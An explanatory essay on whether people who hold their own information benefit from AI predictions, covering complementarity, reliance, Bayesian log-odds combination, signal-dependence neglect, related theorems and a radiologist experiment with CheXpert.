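# Do people benefit from AI predictions when they can check the evidence themselves?

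## The question and the terms it needs

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model supplies a prediction about a case and a person makes the decision. For example, radiologists read X-rays alongside a model's estimate of which diseases are present, and judges see a risk score before they rule on bail. Organisations keep a person involved partly because law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, and partly because they hope the person has information the model lacks. Experiments can test whether that information makes decisions more accurate.

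Suppose a fact-checker has to decide whether a statement is true. The screen shows the statement, the line "AI: 80% likely true" and a search box. The fact-checker can accept the 80%, answer from memory, or spend a minute reading. Reading may turn up decisive evidence, or only what the model had already learned in training. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used almost exactly this screen for an online experiment. Participants saw a statement, an AI's probability that it was true, and a link to a Google search on its subject, and they could enter their own probability on a slider.

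How useful the AI's stated probability is depends first on whether it is calibrated. Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 80% of the statements marked 80% are true. A fact-checker who answers "true" to every such statement will then be right about 80% of the time with no further work. But a calibrated prediction can still be uninformative. About 65% of the statements in Agarwal and colleagues' collection were true, so a model that gave every statement a probability of 65% would have been calibrated but no help in telling true statements from false ones.

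### What the person brings

A person's own information is anything they can bring to a case besides the AI's output. It comes in three kinds, and each affects the usefulness of a prediction differently.

Contextual information is information the model never had. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, use the term for what radiologists know about a patient beyond the chest X-ray, such as the treating doctor's reasons for ordering it, vital signs and laboratory results. Privacy law and logistics make these records hard to obtain for training a model. A prediction based on the X-ray is most useful when the X-ray and the history each reveal part of the answer, and least useful when the history alone settles it. Contextual information can also show that a particular prediction is worthless. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example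 of a formula that predicts well whether a man will go to the cinema on a given evening. If we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should disregard the formula's prediction for that evening.

To make good use of facts that the model lacks, people need to know that it lacks them. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) reports that earlier field research found people are often unaware of exactly which information only they have. Someone who wrongly assumes that the model has taken the laboratory results into account will not adjust the prediction for them.

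A person may also independently interpret the same material the model has processed. If a radiologist and an AI examine the same X-ray and tend to make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's. But the same odd shadow may mislead both, and then their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a physician who does not realise that a recommendation already reflects the key test results, and so counts those results twice. In the paper's model, this mistake can leave the physician worse off than with no AI.

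Evidence that a person can look up differs from both because the person does not yet have it when the prediction appears. How much they find depends on how hard they look, and the prediction can change that. An uncertain figure might lead the fact-checker to search only on the statements where searching is useful. A confident figure might save effort on easy statements, or it might stop a search that would have exposed an error. Economists call the fall in a person's own checking effort crowd-out. Looked-up evidence has one advantage over a second reading of the same material, because it can overturn an answer that the person and the AI both got wrong.

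### Three yardsticks of benefit

Whether people "benefit" from a prediction depends on what their performance is compared with. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the same person alone. This test is sensible where a person must make the decision anyway, but it is easy to pass. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that if the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can pass by always following its advice, which leaves it unclear why a person is involved.

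Complementarity is stricter than augmentation because it requires the person and AI together to do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call this synergy. They discuss an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which one task showed augmentation without complementarity. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. People were 14 points more accurate with the AI than without it, but still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

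Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. The hotel-review result is more typical than the bird result. On average, people working with AI do better than people alone, but worse than whichever is better alone, the person or the AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern in more recent experiments.

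Complementarity has its own weaknesses as a goal. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that it can be established only once the true answers are known, so it gives no guidance to a fact-checker looking at a single statement. It is also relative, so a person who is right 52% of the time and an AI that is right 55% of the time achieve it by reaching 57% together, even though 57% may be useless in practice. It doesn't account for the time and attention the gain required.

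Another measure is how far the assisted person's accuracy falls short of the ideal combination, the accuracy of a statistical rule that weighs the person's judgement and the AI's prediction as well as possible. An analyst takes cases with known answers, fits a rule that predicts the answer from the person's unaided judgement and the AI's output, and checks how often the rule is right on new cases. If the rule does better than the assisted person, the gap shows how much accuracy the person lost by not using the available information well. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) takes a similar approach to human-AI teams, examining whether each party's decisions contain information that the other leaves unused. The rule can use only what the person reported, so it misses anything they knew but did not express in their judgement.

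### How disagreements decide the outcome

A small example shows what separates these yardsticks. A person judges true-or-false statements correctly 70% of the time and an AI 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong where the person is wrong than anywhere else. Multiplying the rates gives the share of cases in each combination:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
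|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56% | 14% |
| Person wrong | 24% | 6% |

The person and the AI agree on 62% of all cases, including 56% where both are right. There are only two possible answers, so when they agree, the person has nothing to settle unless they find new evidence. The two disagree on the other 38%, made up of 24% where the AI is right and 14% where the person is right. If the person settles a share *s* of the disagreements correctly, their final accuracy is 56% + 38% × *s*.

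The person does better than their own 70% if *s* exceeds 14/38, or about 37%, and better than the AI's 80% if *s* exceeds 24/38, or just over 63%. Tossing a coin over every disagreement would give 75%, so augmentation requires no judgement in this example. Settling every disagreement correctly would give 94%, because both parties are wrong in the other 6% of cases.

The condition for beating the AI has an equivalent form that is easier to check. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show that, if the person and the AI's shared answer is always kept when they agree, the combination beats the AI exactly when the person is right in more than half of the cases where they override it. The person can therefore improve on the AI without being right in most disagreements, as long as they choose well when to override.

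The 94% ceiling is different from the ideal combination, because reaching it would require knowing who is right in every case. Suppose the rule has only the two verdicts to work with, true and false statements are equally common, and neither the person nor the AI leans towards one answer. The best the rule can do is side with the AI every time, so the ideal combination is 80%, no better than the AI alone. To do better, the rule needs information about which cases the person is more likely than the AI to get right.

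A person's confidence can help determine when to use their answer and when to use the AI's. Suppose the person knows the subject of half the statements and gets 90% of those right, but guesses at the rest and gets 50% right, for an average of 70%. If the AI is right on 80% of each half, using the person's answers on familiar subjects and the AI's on unfamiliar ones gives 85% accuracy.

Independence is a generous assumption when both parties have read the same material. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, write the share of cases on which both are wrong as

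*e*ₕ*e*ₘ + ρ√(*e*ₕ(1 − *e*ₕ)*e*ₘ(1 − *e*ₘ)),

where *e*ₕ and *e*ₘ are the error rates of the human and the machine and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, the 6% in the table becomes 11.5%. Disagreements shrink from 38% of cases to 27%, with the AI right in 18.5 points and the person in 8.5. The person must now settle about 69% of disagreements correctly just to match the AI, and perfect settling yields only 88.5%. Overlap therefore lowers the possible gain and makes it harder to get.

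### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief about how good the model is, or their willingness to depend on it. Reliance is whether their final decision follows the model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) also treats trust as an attitude and reliance as an observable behaviour. Trust influences reliance. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, argues that it does so particularly when a system is too complex for people to understand completely.

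People's trust in an AI can still differ from their reliance on it. A fact-checker who distrusts the AI may follow it because their shift is about to end, and one who trusts it may overrule it on a subject they know well. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the other influences on reliance. Recording people's decisions is therefore a better way to measure reliance than asking how much they trust the AI.

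Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. In the worked example, over-reliance loses some of the 14 points that only the person would get right, and under-reliance loses some of the 24 that only the AI would get right. A person can avoid over-reliance entirely by ignoring the AI, and score 70%, or avoid under-reliance entirely by always following it, and score 80%.

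Measuring either requires some idea of what the person would have answered without the AI. Most experiments ask for a first answer, show the AI's, and then ask for a final one. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used steps of this kind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer matches the AI's advice, because the person may just have kept their own answer.

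One of the clinical data sets that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed shows why it matters whether people follow AI advice too often or too rarely. Medical professionals from the University Hospital of Siena classified electrocardiograms, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. Their accuracy rose from 59% alone to 66% with advice, but the AI's was 70%, so there was augmentation (they did better than they had alone) without complementarity (they did not beat the AI). When they had been right and the AI wrong, they kept their answer in 71 of 83 cases. When the AI had been right and they had been wrong, they switched in only 71 of 173. Overall, they resolved 55% of these disagreements correctly, and they would have needed about 68% to beat the AI.

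Campagner and colleagues attribute failures like this one to a "dominance trap", in which people become less willing to correct a strong AI. The electrocardiogram counts don't fit that description well, because the doctors caught most of the AI's errors that they had not made themselves. They fell short mainly because they didn't correct their own errors.

If a study doesn't record people's answers before they see the AI's, researchers can compare people who have AI help with people who don't. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where raters checked AI-written sentences and could research them online. They counted over-reliance as present if assisted raters did worse than unassisted ones on the sentences that the AI assistant had judged wrongly. This avoids blaming the AI for mistakes that people would have made anyway. One drawback,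 which they concede, is that an assistant may reach the wrong verdict and still display sources that help a careful reader reach the right one.

Four kinds of evidence help answer whether people with their own information benefit from AI predictions: formal theory, controlled experiments with doctors and lay participants, analyses that pool many such experiments, and records of systems in everyday use.

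## Theory: what a prediction adds to what a person already knows

Formal theory starts with an ideal reasoner and then covers what changes when real people fall short of the ideal. Economists call this reasoner a Bayesian, after Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability. On average, an extra signal can never harm a Bayesian with correct beliefs, because they could ignore it and do exactly as well as before. They therefore act on it only where they expect to gain. Amin and colleagues define a signal's value as the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could get by using it, so the value can be zero but not negative.

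Suppose that, given what a fact-checker knows, statements of a certain kind are each 70% likely to be true. An AI that is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the fact-checker's, marks each statement true or false. It will mark 62% of them true, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of those to about 90%. The probability of the other 38% drops to about 37%, so the fact-checker should switch to "false" on those. Without the AI, they would answer "true" every time and be right on 70% of the statements. With it, they are right on 80%, because the switches correct more answers than they spoil.

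The condition that beliefs be correct is hard to meet, because the fact-checker has to know how reliable the AI is, how reliable they are themselves, and how much both rely on the same evidence. The argument is also about the person's overall benefit, which depends on effort as well as accuracy. A fact-checker who could reach 85% accuracy by reading for a minute may reasonably settle for the AI's 80% if saving the minute matters more to them than five percentage points. Without the AI, they might have done the reading and been more accurate. So when people can choose how much effort to spend, a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that they reasoned badly.

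### Adding up evidence in log-odds

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Suppose the prior, the probability before anyone has looked at the particular statement, is 50%. Suppose also that the two signals are independent, meaning that among true statements, and also among false ones, knowing the person's judgement would not help anyone guess the AI's. The odds then multiply to 7/3 × 4 = 28/3, which is a probability of about 90%.

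Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85 and those of 80% are 1.39. Their sum is 2.23, which converts back to 90%. Evidence against the statement counts as negative, so an AI prediction of 20% contributes −1.39. The sum is then −0.54, which converts to about 37%.

The AI adds its log-likelihood ratio to the sum. This is the logarithm of how many times more often it gives that output on true statements than on false ones. With a 50% prior, it equals the log-odds of the AI's stated probability. With any other prior, adding the person's log-odds to the AI's counts the prior twice, so the prior's log-odds must be subtracted once. If 65% of all statements are true, a person at 70% and an independent AI at 80% should together reach about 83%, not the 90% they would reach without the subtraction.

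In 1980 the economist David Grether proposed a way to describe people who depart from this rule. In their paper on radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues apply his model to AI predictions:

final log-odds = *b* × (log-likelihood ratio of the AI's signal) + *d* × (log-odds from one's own information)

A Bayesian has *b* = *d* = 1. They also calculate the AI's likelihood ratio given what they already know, so that evidence the two share does not count twice. Agarwal and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88 for their radiologists. For a person who starts at 70%, with a 50% prior and independent signals, those weights give the following:

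| AI's probability | Bayesian ends at | Person with *b* = 0.26, *d* = 0.88 ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 75% |
| 20% | 37% | 60% |

In the top row, the two sources agree, yet the person ends up less confident than the AI alone. In the bottom row, the AI's evidence is stronger and should reverse the decision, but the person still answers "true". A Bayesian who starts at 70% would switch once the AI's probability fell below 30%, whereas a person with the estimated weights would switch only once it fell below about 5%.

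Different values of *b* and *d* correspond to different kinds of error. Automation neglect means giving the AI's signal less weight than one's own (*b* below *d*), and automation bias means giving it more (*b* above *d*). AI neglect means a *b* below 1, whatever *d* is, and overconfidence means a *d* above 1. Someone with *b* = *d* = 0.5 shows AI neglect without automation neglect. They respond too weakly to both signals, so they stay too close to even odds. The radiologists' weights show automation neglect and AI neglect, but not overconfidence.

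### Why under-weighting alone does no harm

If automation neglect is the only error, so that *b* is below 1 and *d* equals 1, a prediction can still only help. The person moves in the right direction from their own starting point but stops short of where a Bayesian would. If they cross the line between "true" and "false", a Bayesian would cross it too. For example, a person at 55% who sees an AI prediction of 20% and uses *b* = 0.26 drops to 46% and switches. A Bayesian would drop to 23% and also switch. The neglectful person therefore misses many good switches but makes no bad ones. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds for every combination of signals, however much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

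Over-weighting has no such protection, because the person can overshoot. Suppose someone at 70% gives the AI double weight (*b* = 2, *d* = 1). If the AI's probability is 35%, the correct combined probability is about 56%, so they should keep their original decision. Instead, they fall to 40% and switch. If the AI only ever gives 35% or 65%, this person follows it in every disagreement. They are then right 65% of the time, compared with 70% if they had relied on their own judgement.

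The proof that neglect is harmless requires *d* to be exactly 1, and the estimate is 0.88. The difference is irrelevant when the person acts on any probability above 50%, because then only the ratio of the weights affects the choice. It can matter when one mistake is worse than the other. For example, a doctor who treats only above 80% might be at 81% alone and then see an AI prediction of 55%. The combined evidence supports about 84%, but a doctor using the estimated weights arrives at 79% and withholds treatment they would have given without the AI. Such cases lie close to the threshold, so this is probably a minor source of harm.

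### Counting the same evidence twice

An AI prediction adds nothing if it is based only on evidence the person has already taken into account. Suppose the fact-checker has read a news report closely and the AI's 80% comes from a garbled summary of the same report. The summary makes the statement look more likely than the report does, but it adds no evidence. Once the fact-checker has read the report, the AI's figure is equally likely whether the statement is true or false. Its log-likelihood ratio is therefore zero, and the right answer stays at 70% whether the AI shows 80% or 20%.

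Signal dependence neglect means treating the AI's signal as independent in a case like this. A person who does so but otherwise follows Bayes' rule arrives at 90%, 20 points too high. The same person using the radiologists' weights arrives at 75%, only 5 points too high. Automation neglect therefore reduces the error from double counting, so persuading people to give an AI more weight could make them worse off if nobody also tells them what its predictions are based on.

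Double counting usually makes a person's estimate too extreme, but it can also move the estimate in the wrong direction. Imagine 200 patients, half of them with pneumonia. A shadow is visible on the X-rays of 70 of the sick patients and 30 of the healthy ones, so a doctor who sees the shadow puts the chance of pneumonia at 70%. The AI gives 50 of the patients a probability of 60%, and 30 of them are sick, so it is calibrated. But 39 of the 50 have the shadow, and only 21 of those are sick. A patient with a shadow and an AI probability of 60% therefore has about a 54% chance of pneumonia, so the doctor should lower her estimate. If she treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence, she will raise it instead, because 60% is above the 50% base rate.

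A doctor who counts the AI's 60% as separate support for the diagnosis would raise their estimate from 70% to about 78%. They should lower it, because this AI usually gives a higher figure when a shadow is visible and the patient is sick, so 60% is evidence against the diagnosis. If the doctor treats patients when the estimate is above 75%, the prediction has led to a treatment that neither the doctor's own reading nor the full evidence supports.

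Agarwal and colleagues show that, for any positive *b* and *d*, a person who neglects dependence can receive signals that leave them worse off with the AI than without it. A low *b* makes harmful switches rarer but cannot eliminate them.

### New information against misuse

How the errors balance out over many cases is the subject of Amin and colleagues' framework. They prove that

benefit of the AI = value of its new information − loss from misusing it

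The value of the new information is how much a Bayesian who already has the person's signal would gain from also seeing the AI's. The loss from misuse is the average distance between that Bayesian's answer and the person's. The proof applies to squared error and related measures. It compares the assisted person with someone who makes the best possible use of their own information without the AI.

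We can measure how much the AI helps the fact-checker at 70% by squared error, the squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Alone, the fact-checker averages 0.210. A Bayesian with access to the independent AI would average 0.143, a reduction of 0.067. A person with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88 averages 0.176, so misusing the AI's information loses 0.034, about half of the possible reduction. This person's decisions are no more accurate than they would be without the AI, because neither of its two possible signals is strong enough to change their verdict. An experiment that recorded only final verdicts would therefore show no benefit, even though the person's probabilities improved modestly.

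How much an AI's prediction adds to what a person already knows can differ greatly from how accurate the AI is alone. An accurate AI adds little for an expert who has already drawn the same conclusions from the same X-ray. But an AI whose predictions would not change any treatment alone can change treatment when combined with a doctor's evidence. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Considered alone, a flag from either means only a 6.5% chance of disease, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If their evidence is independent, flags from both mean an 83% chance.

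To study overlap in general, Amin and colleagues assume that the truth is a quantity and that many small, independent clues point to it. The person has some of the clues and the AI has others, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate each source is but treats the two as independent. In this model, even a weak AI helps if the overlap is below one half. Above one half, a weak AI does harm, because double counting the shared clues reduces accuracy more than the few new clues improve it.

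Suppose the overlap is 60% and the person's own information is as precise as the prior (precision is the inverse of the variance, so smaller errors mean higher precision). An AI with less than 0.4 times the person's precision makes the person do worse. If the AI's precision is between 0.4 and about 1.2 times the person's, the assisted person does better than either the person or the AI alone. Above that range, the AI alone does better than the assisted person. If the overlap exceeds 75%, the assisted person is never the best of the three.

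Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice as AI improves. That conclusion assumes that people never learn to allow for overlap. A Bayesian in the same model would always improve on the AI's prediction, however accurate the AI, as long as they had information it lacked. The model also leaves out automation neglect, which would reduce the double counting. Amin and colleagues have not measured overlap in any real profession, so nobody can yet say whether it is above or below one half in radiology or fact-checking.

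### Why calibration does not tell two agents whom to trust

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no fixed rule for deciding between a person's prediction and an AI's can be safe, even if both are calibrated. This includes the rule of following whichever is more confident.

Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions and any rule that turns the parties' stated probabilities into an answer. They call a rule reliable if, in every possible situation, it does at least as well as the *least* accurate party. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity, yet the only rules that meet it in effect always follow the same party. The one real exception is that a rule may safely follow another party when that party states a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

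A small example built with their method shows how confidence misleads. Take 38 statements on which a person and an AI give these probabilities of "true":

| Number of statements | Truth | Person | AI | The more confident party is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | True | 70% | 20% | the AI, which is wrong |
| 3 | False | 70% | 0% | the AI, which is right |
| 28 | False | 0% | 20% | the person, who is right |

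A calibrated person and a calibrated AI each judge the same 38 statements. The person gives 70% to ten statements, of which seven are true, and the AI gives 20% to 35 statements, of which seven are true. Each is certain and correct about the rest. The person is therefore right on 35 statements and the AI on 31. Following whichever is more confident also gets 31 right. If 38 more statements are added with the roles reversed, the person and the AI are each right on 66 of the 76, or 87%, but following the more confident one gets 62 right, or 82%.

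In the top row the person is at 70% and the AI at 20%, as in the worked example on log-odds. The right combined answer there was 37%, but here every statement with that pair of figures is true. The stated probabilities are equally well calibrated in both examples, but the two parties' errors are related differently. A good decision depends on how often statements are true when the person is at 70% and the AI is at 20%. Calibration doesn't show this, because it describes each party separately.

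Peng and colleagues point out two ways around this problem. If the parties' errors are independent, simple pooling works, which is why a majority of independent jurors is right more often than a single juror. But nobody can guarantee that a person's errors are independent of a model's. The other way is to collect cases with known answers and learn from them who tends to be right when the two disagree. The exception for certainty is also useful in practice, because one party can make the decisions while the other steps in only for obvious errors, as someone who knows about the broken leg would overrule the formula that predicts cinema visits.

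The theorem is about what a rule can guarantee in every possible situation, including contrived ones like the example, so a rule that fails there may still do well on ordinary cases. It also applies only when accuracy is measured by counting right and wrong answers. Under squared error, the average of the two probabilities is always at least as accurate as the less accurate of the two. Still, the theorem shows that perfect reasoning about one's own reliability wouldn't be enough to guarantee a benefit from AI, so some failures to benefit may have nothing to do with bias.

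### A guaranteed gain when the AI's quality is uncertain

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a more common situation. A person knows their own track record and can see how the AI's forecasts compare with their own, but doesn't know how accurate the AI's forecasts are. For example, a scientist can easily ask a language model to predict the results of many experiments, but has to run the experiments to learn which predictions were right. Byun and Wilder ask when such a person can find a rule for using the AI that beats their own judgement at every level of AI accuracy the person considers possible. Despite the paper's title, such a rule guarantees augmentation, because it is compared only with the person working alone.

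If the person knows how accurate the AI is, they gain whenever the part of its forecast that they could not have predicted from their own is correlated at all with the truth. If they don't know, they are still certain to gain if the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with theirs. They can then start from their own forecast and adjust it by a cautious fraction of the difference between the AI's forecast and the one they expected from it.

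Positively correlated errors make the guarantee harder to get. In the version of the model with normally distributed errors, it exists only if

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's judgement that is noise)

where γ is the largest covariance between the two parties' errors that the person thinks possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth. For example, let the truth have a variance of 1 and let δ be 0.4. If the person's judgement explains half of the variation in the truth, the noise share is 0.5 and the guarantee survives shared error of up to 0.2. If it explains 80%, the noise share is 0.2 and the limit falls to 0.08. An expert therefore has less reason than a novice to lean on an AI of uncertain quality that makes similar mistakes. Byun and Wilder see this as a shift towards automation, since the AI is useful mainly where the person is weak.

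They then measured the correlation between human and AI errors in two collections of forecasts. It was positive in both, which is the difficult case. The first collection had 7,383 human forecasts on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Their errors had a correlation of 0.963 with those of GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI. The second had human forecasts of the effects found in 43 social science survey experiments, and their errors had a correlation of 0.216 with those of the smaller GPT-5-mini.

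There is reason to doubt the ForecastBench figure. When outcomes are yes or no, forecasters' errors are somewhat correlated even if they all used different evidence, because an event that few people expected makes every cautious forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human forecasts were also strangely inaccurate, with a mean squared error of 0.514, when answering 50% to every question would give 0.25. When Byun and Wilder told GPT-5 to make a deliberately unreasonable forecast, opposite to what forecasters typically say, its error fell from 0.451 to 0.216. These results suggest either a problem with how the data set pairs forecasts with outcomes or a very unusual set of questions. The lower figure from the survey experiments is probably the better estimate, though it comes from far fewer cases.

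Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models' errors differ from people's by changing the instructions, for example by asking for reasoning unlike a human forecaster's. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and task, the contrarian instruction on the survey experiments, produced a negative correlation (−0.338). In that case, combining the model's forecasts with the human ones reduced squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

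Byun and Wilder's data also provide a test of Peng and colleagues' recommendation to learn from past cases how human and model errors are related. They fitted a rule for combining human and model forecasts on all topics but one, then applied it to the topic left out. For surveys on gender norms, this rule did as well as one fitted on that topic. For surveys on attitudes to immigration, its squared error was about six times as large. These comparisons are rough, with only 43 experiments spread over ten topics, but they suggest that what is learned on some topics about whether to trust the person or the model may not apply to others.

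### What theory cannot settle

None of these results predicts which errors people will make. Grether's equation accommodates any values of *b* and *d*, so it allows both automation neglect and automation bias. Amin and colleagues assume that people neglect dependence because earlier experiments found that they do, and a different assumption would change every threshold in their model. Only observation can show whether doctors or fact-checkers discount an AI, defer to it, or count its evidence twice.

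The estimated weights do not explain why people behave as they do. With independent signals and a 50% prior, a person with *b* = 0.26 responds to an AI prediction of 80% exactly as a Bayesian would who believed the figure should be 59%. The same response could therefore come from faulty reasoning or from sound reasoning based on a low opinion of the AI. Agarwal and colleagues leave open which explanation fits their radiologists. Accurate information about the model's record would help people with a low opinion of it, but might do nothing for people whose reasoning is faulty. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to measure what people believe about the model's accuracy, as well as how much they change their own estimates when they see its prediction.

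## Experiments with doctors who know more about the patient than the model

The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 in the worked examples come from an experiment in which Agarwal and colleagues controlled what radiologists knew about a patient and whether they saw an AI's prediction. They first circulated the study in 2023 and revised the analysis in August 2026. Chest X-rays suit this question because the image alone often isn't enough to settle the diagnosis. A cloudy area may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient's notes mention a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is the likelier explanation. Without a cough, blood becomes more plausible, and so does cancer. The radiologists could read such notes for some patients, but the AI only had the X-ray.

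### How the experiment worked

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's health system. The AI was CheXpert, an image model from 2019 that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy and looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions. They also had to answer questions correctly, including whether the AI used the clinical history, so they knew that only they had this information.

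The radiologists saw each X-ray in one of four ways: alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the clinical history, or with both. They gave a probability for each condition on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad conditions, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The experiment had three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' cases, 15 in each of the four forms, and never saw a patient twice. Memory therefore can't affect the comparison, but this design also can't show how the same radiologist judges the same patient with and without the AI. In the second, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 cases in all four forms, with at least two weeks between sessions. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with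 it.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York to judge every patient from the X-ray and the history. The researchers counted a condition as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%. A participating radiologist's error is the difference between their probability and the panel's verdict, so giving 30% to a condition that the panel judged absent is an error of 0.30.

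### An average effect of almost zero

Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI with the radiologists using the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition is given a higher probability of having it than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The ideal combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's unaided report scored 0.88, a small gain over the AI alone.

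Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%, from about 0.226 to 0.217. The AI's predictions did not reduce it. Their estimated effect was an increase of 0.003 with a standard error of 0.004, so the true effect could be a small benefit or a small harm. The estimate was about the same whether or not the radiologists also had the history.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' own probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's, and they spent about 4% longer on each case. Their average error stayed flat because gains on some cases offset losses on others. Their error fell when the AI's predicted probability of a condition was below 20%, but rose when the prediction was in the middle of the range. Mid-range predictions also increased the share of the radiologists' treatment recommendations that disagreed with the panel.

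Agarwal and colleagues found a similar split when they grouped cases by the radiologists' unaided opinion. The AI helped where radiologists had been unsure and did harm where they had been confident that a condition was absent. This split is weaker evidence than the first because it uses the same unaided report to group each case and to measure the AI's effect. A report that was unusually low by chance would probably be followed by a higher one even without any help. The first split doesn't have this problem because it groups cases by the AI's prediction, which is fixed for each patient.

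Low probabilities also tend to score well on this error measure, because the panel found the two conditions in only about 15% of its verdicts. Someone who answered 0% every time would have had an average error of about 0.15, well below the radiologists' 0.23. Moving from 10% to 30% on an ambiguous X-ray will usually increase the measured error, even where the image justified the change. This can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists' recommendations got worse as well as their probabilities.

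### Which mistakes explain the pattern

A Bayesian with correct beliefs would not do worse when the AI is uncertain, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes that would produce this result. They used the second and third designs, which gave them 11,420 pairs of judgements. In each pair, the same radiologist judged the same patient and condition once with the AI and once without.

They estimated *b* and *d* in three steps. First, they used the probability each radiologist gave without the AI as a measure of that radiologist's own information. Next, they trained a machine-learning model on the panel's verdicts to estimate how strongly each AI prediction counted for or against a condition. Finally, they found the two weights that best reproduced the probabilities radiologists gave with the AI. A single unaided reading contains some chance variation, so they used other radiologists' readings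 of the same patient to correct for it.

The second step depends on what the radiologist takes into account. Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions:

| How the radiologist treats the AI's prediction | *b* | *d* | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent of their own reading | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allowing for their own reading of the same condition | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
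| Allowing for both parties' readings of all conditions | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The first version, which includes signal dependence neglect, fits far better than the others. The clearest reason is that when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' average probability rose, whereas a Bayesian's would have fallen. The version that allows for both parties' readings of all conditions also predicts a fall. These conditions are fairly rare, so a prediction of 30% looks like evidence of disease to someone who treats it as independent of their own reading, but it can be mild evidence against disease to someone who has already taken the visible signs into account. This is why the doctor in the pneumonia example should have lowered her estimate.

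Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the cases by how a prediction's value to the radiologist compared with its value taken alone:

| Value of the AI's prediction to someone with the radiologist's information | Share of cases | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Points the same way and is at least as strong | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Points the same way but is weaker | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Points the other way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

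Weighted by their share of cases, the changes add up to an increase of about 0.002, close to the average effect of zero. The AI helped a good deal in a quarter of cases and did modest harm in the rest. The best-fitting version predicts the direction of the change correctly in all three groups, but not the size. In the top row, for example, it predicts a fall of only 0.018. It describes reasonably well which mistakes the radiologists made but predicts the size of their effects poorly.

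The radiologists' estimates may also have drifted upwards because the AI's predictions in the first design averaged about 31%, roughly twice the rate at which the panel found the two conditions. Radiologists who took those predictions at face value would have ended up with estimates that were too high, even if they had allowed for the overlap with their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues rule out another explanation, that fear of being sued makes radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it, because radiologists did lower theirs when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

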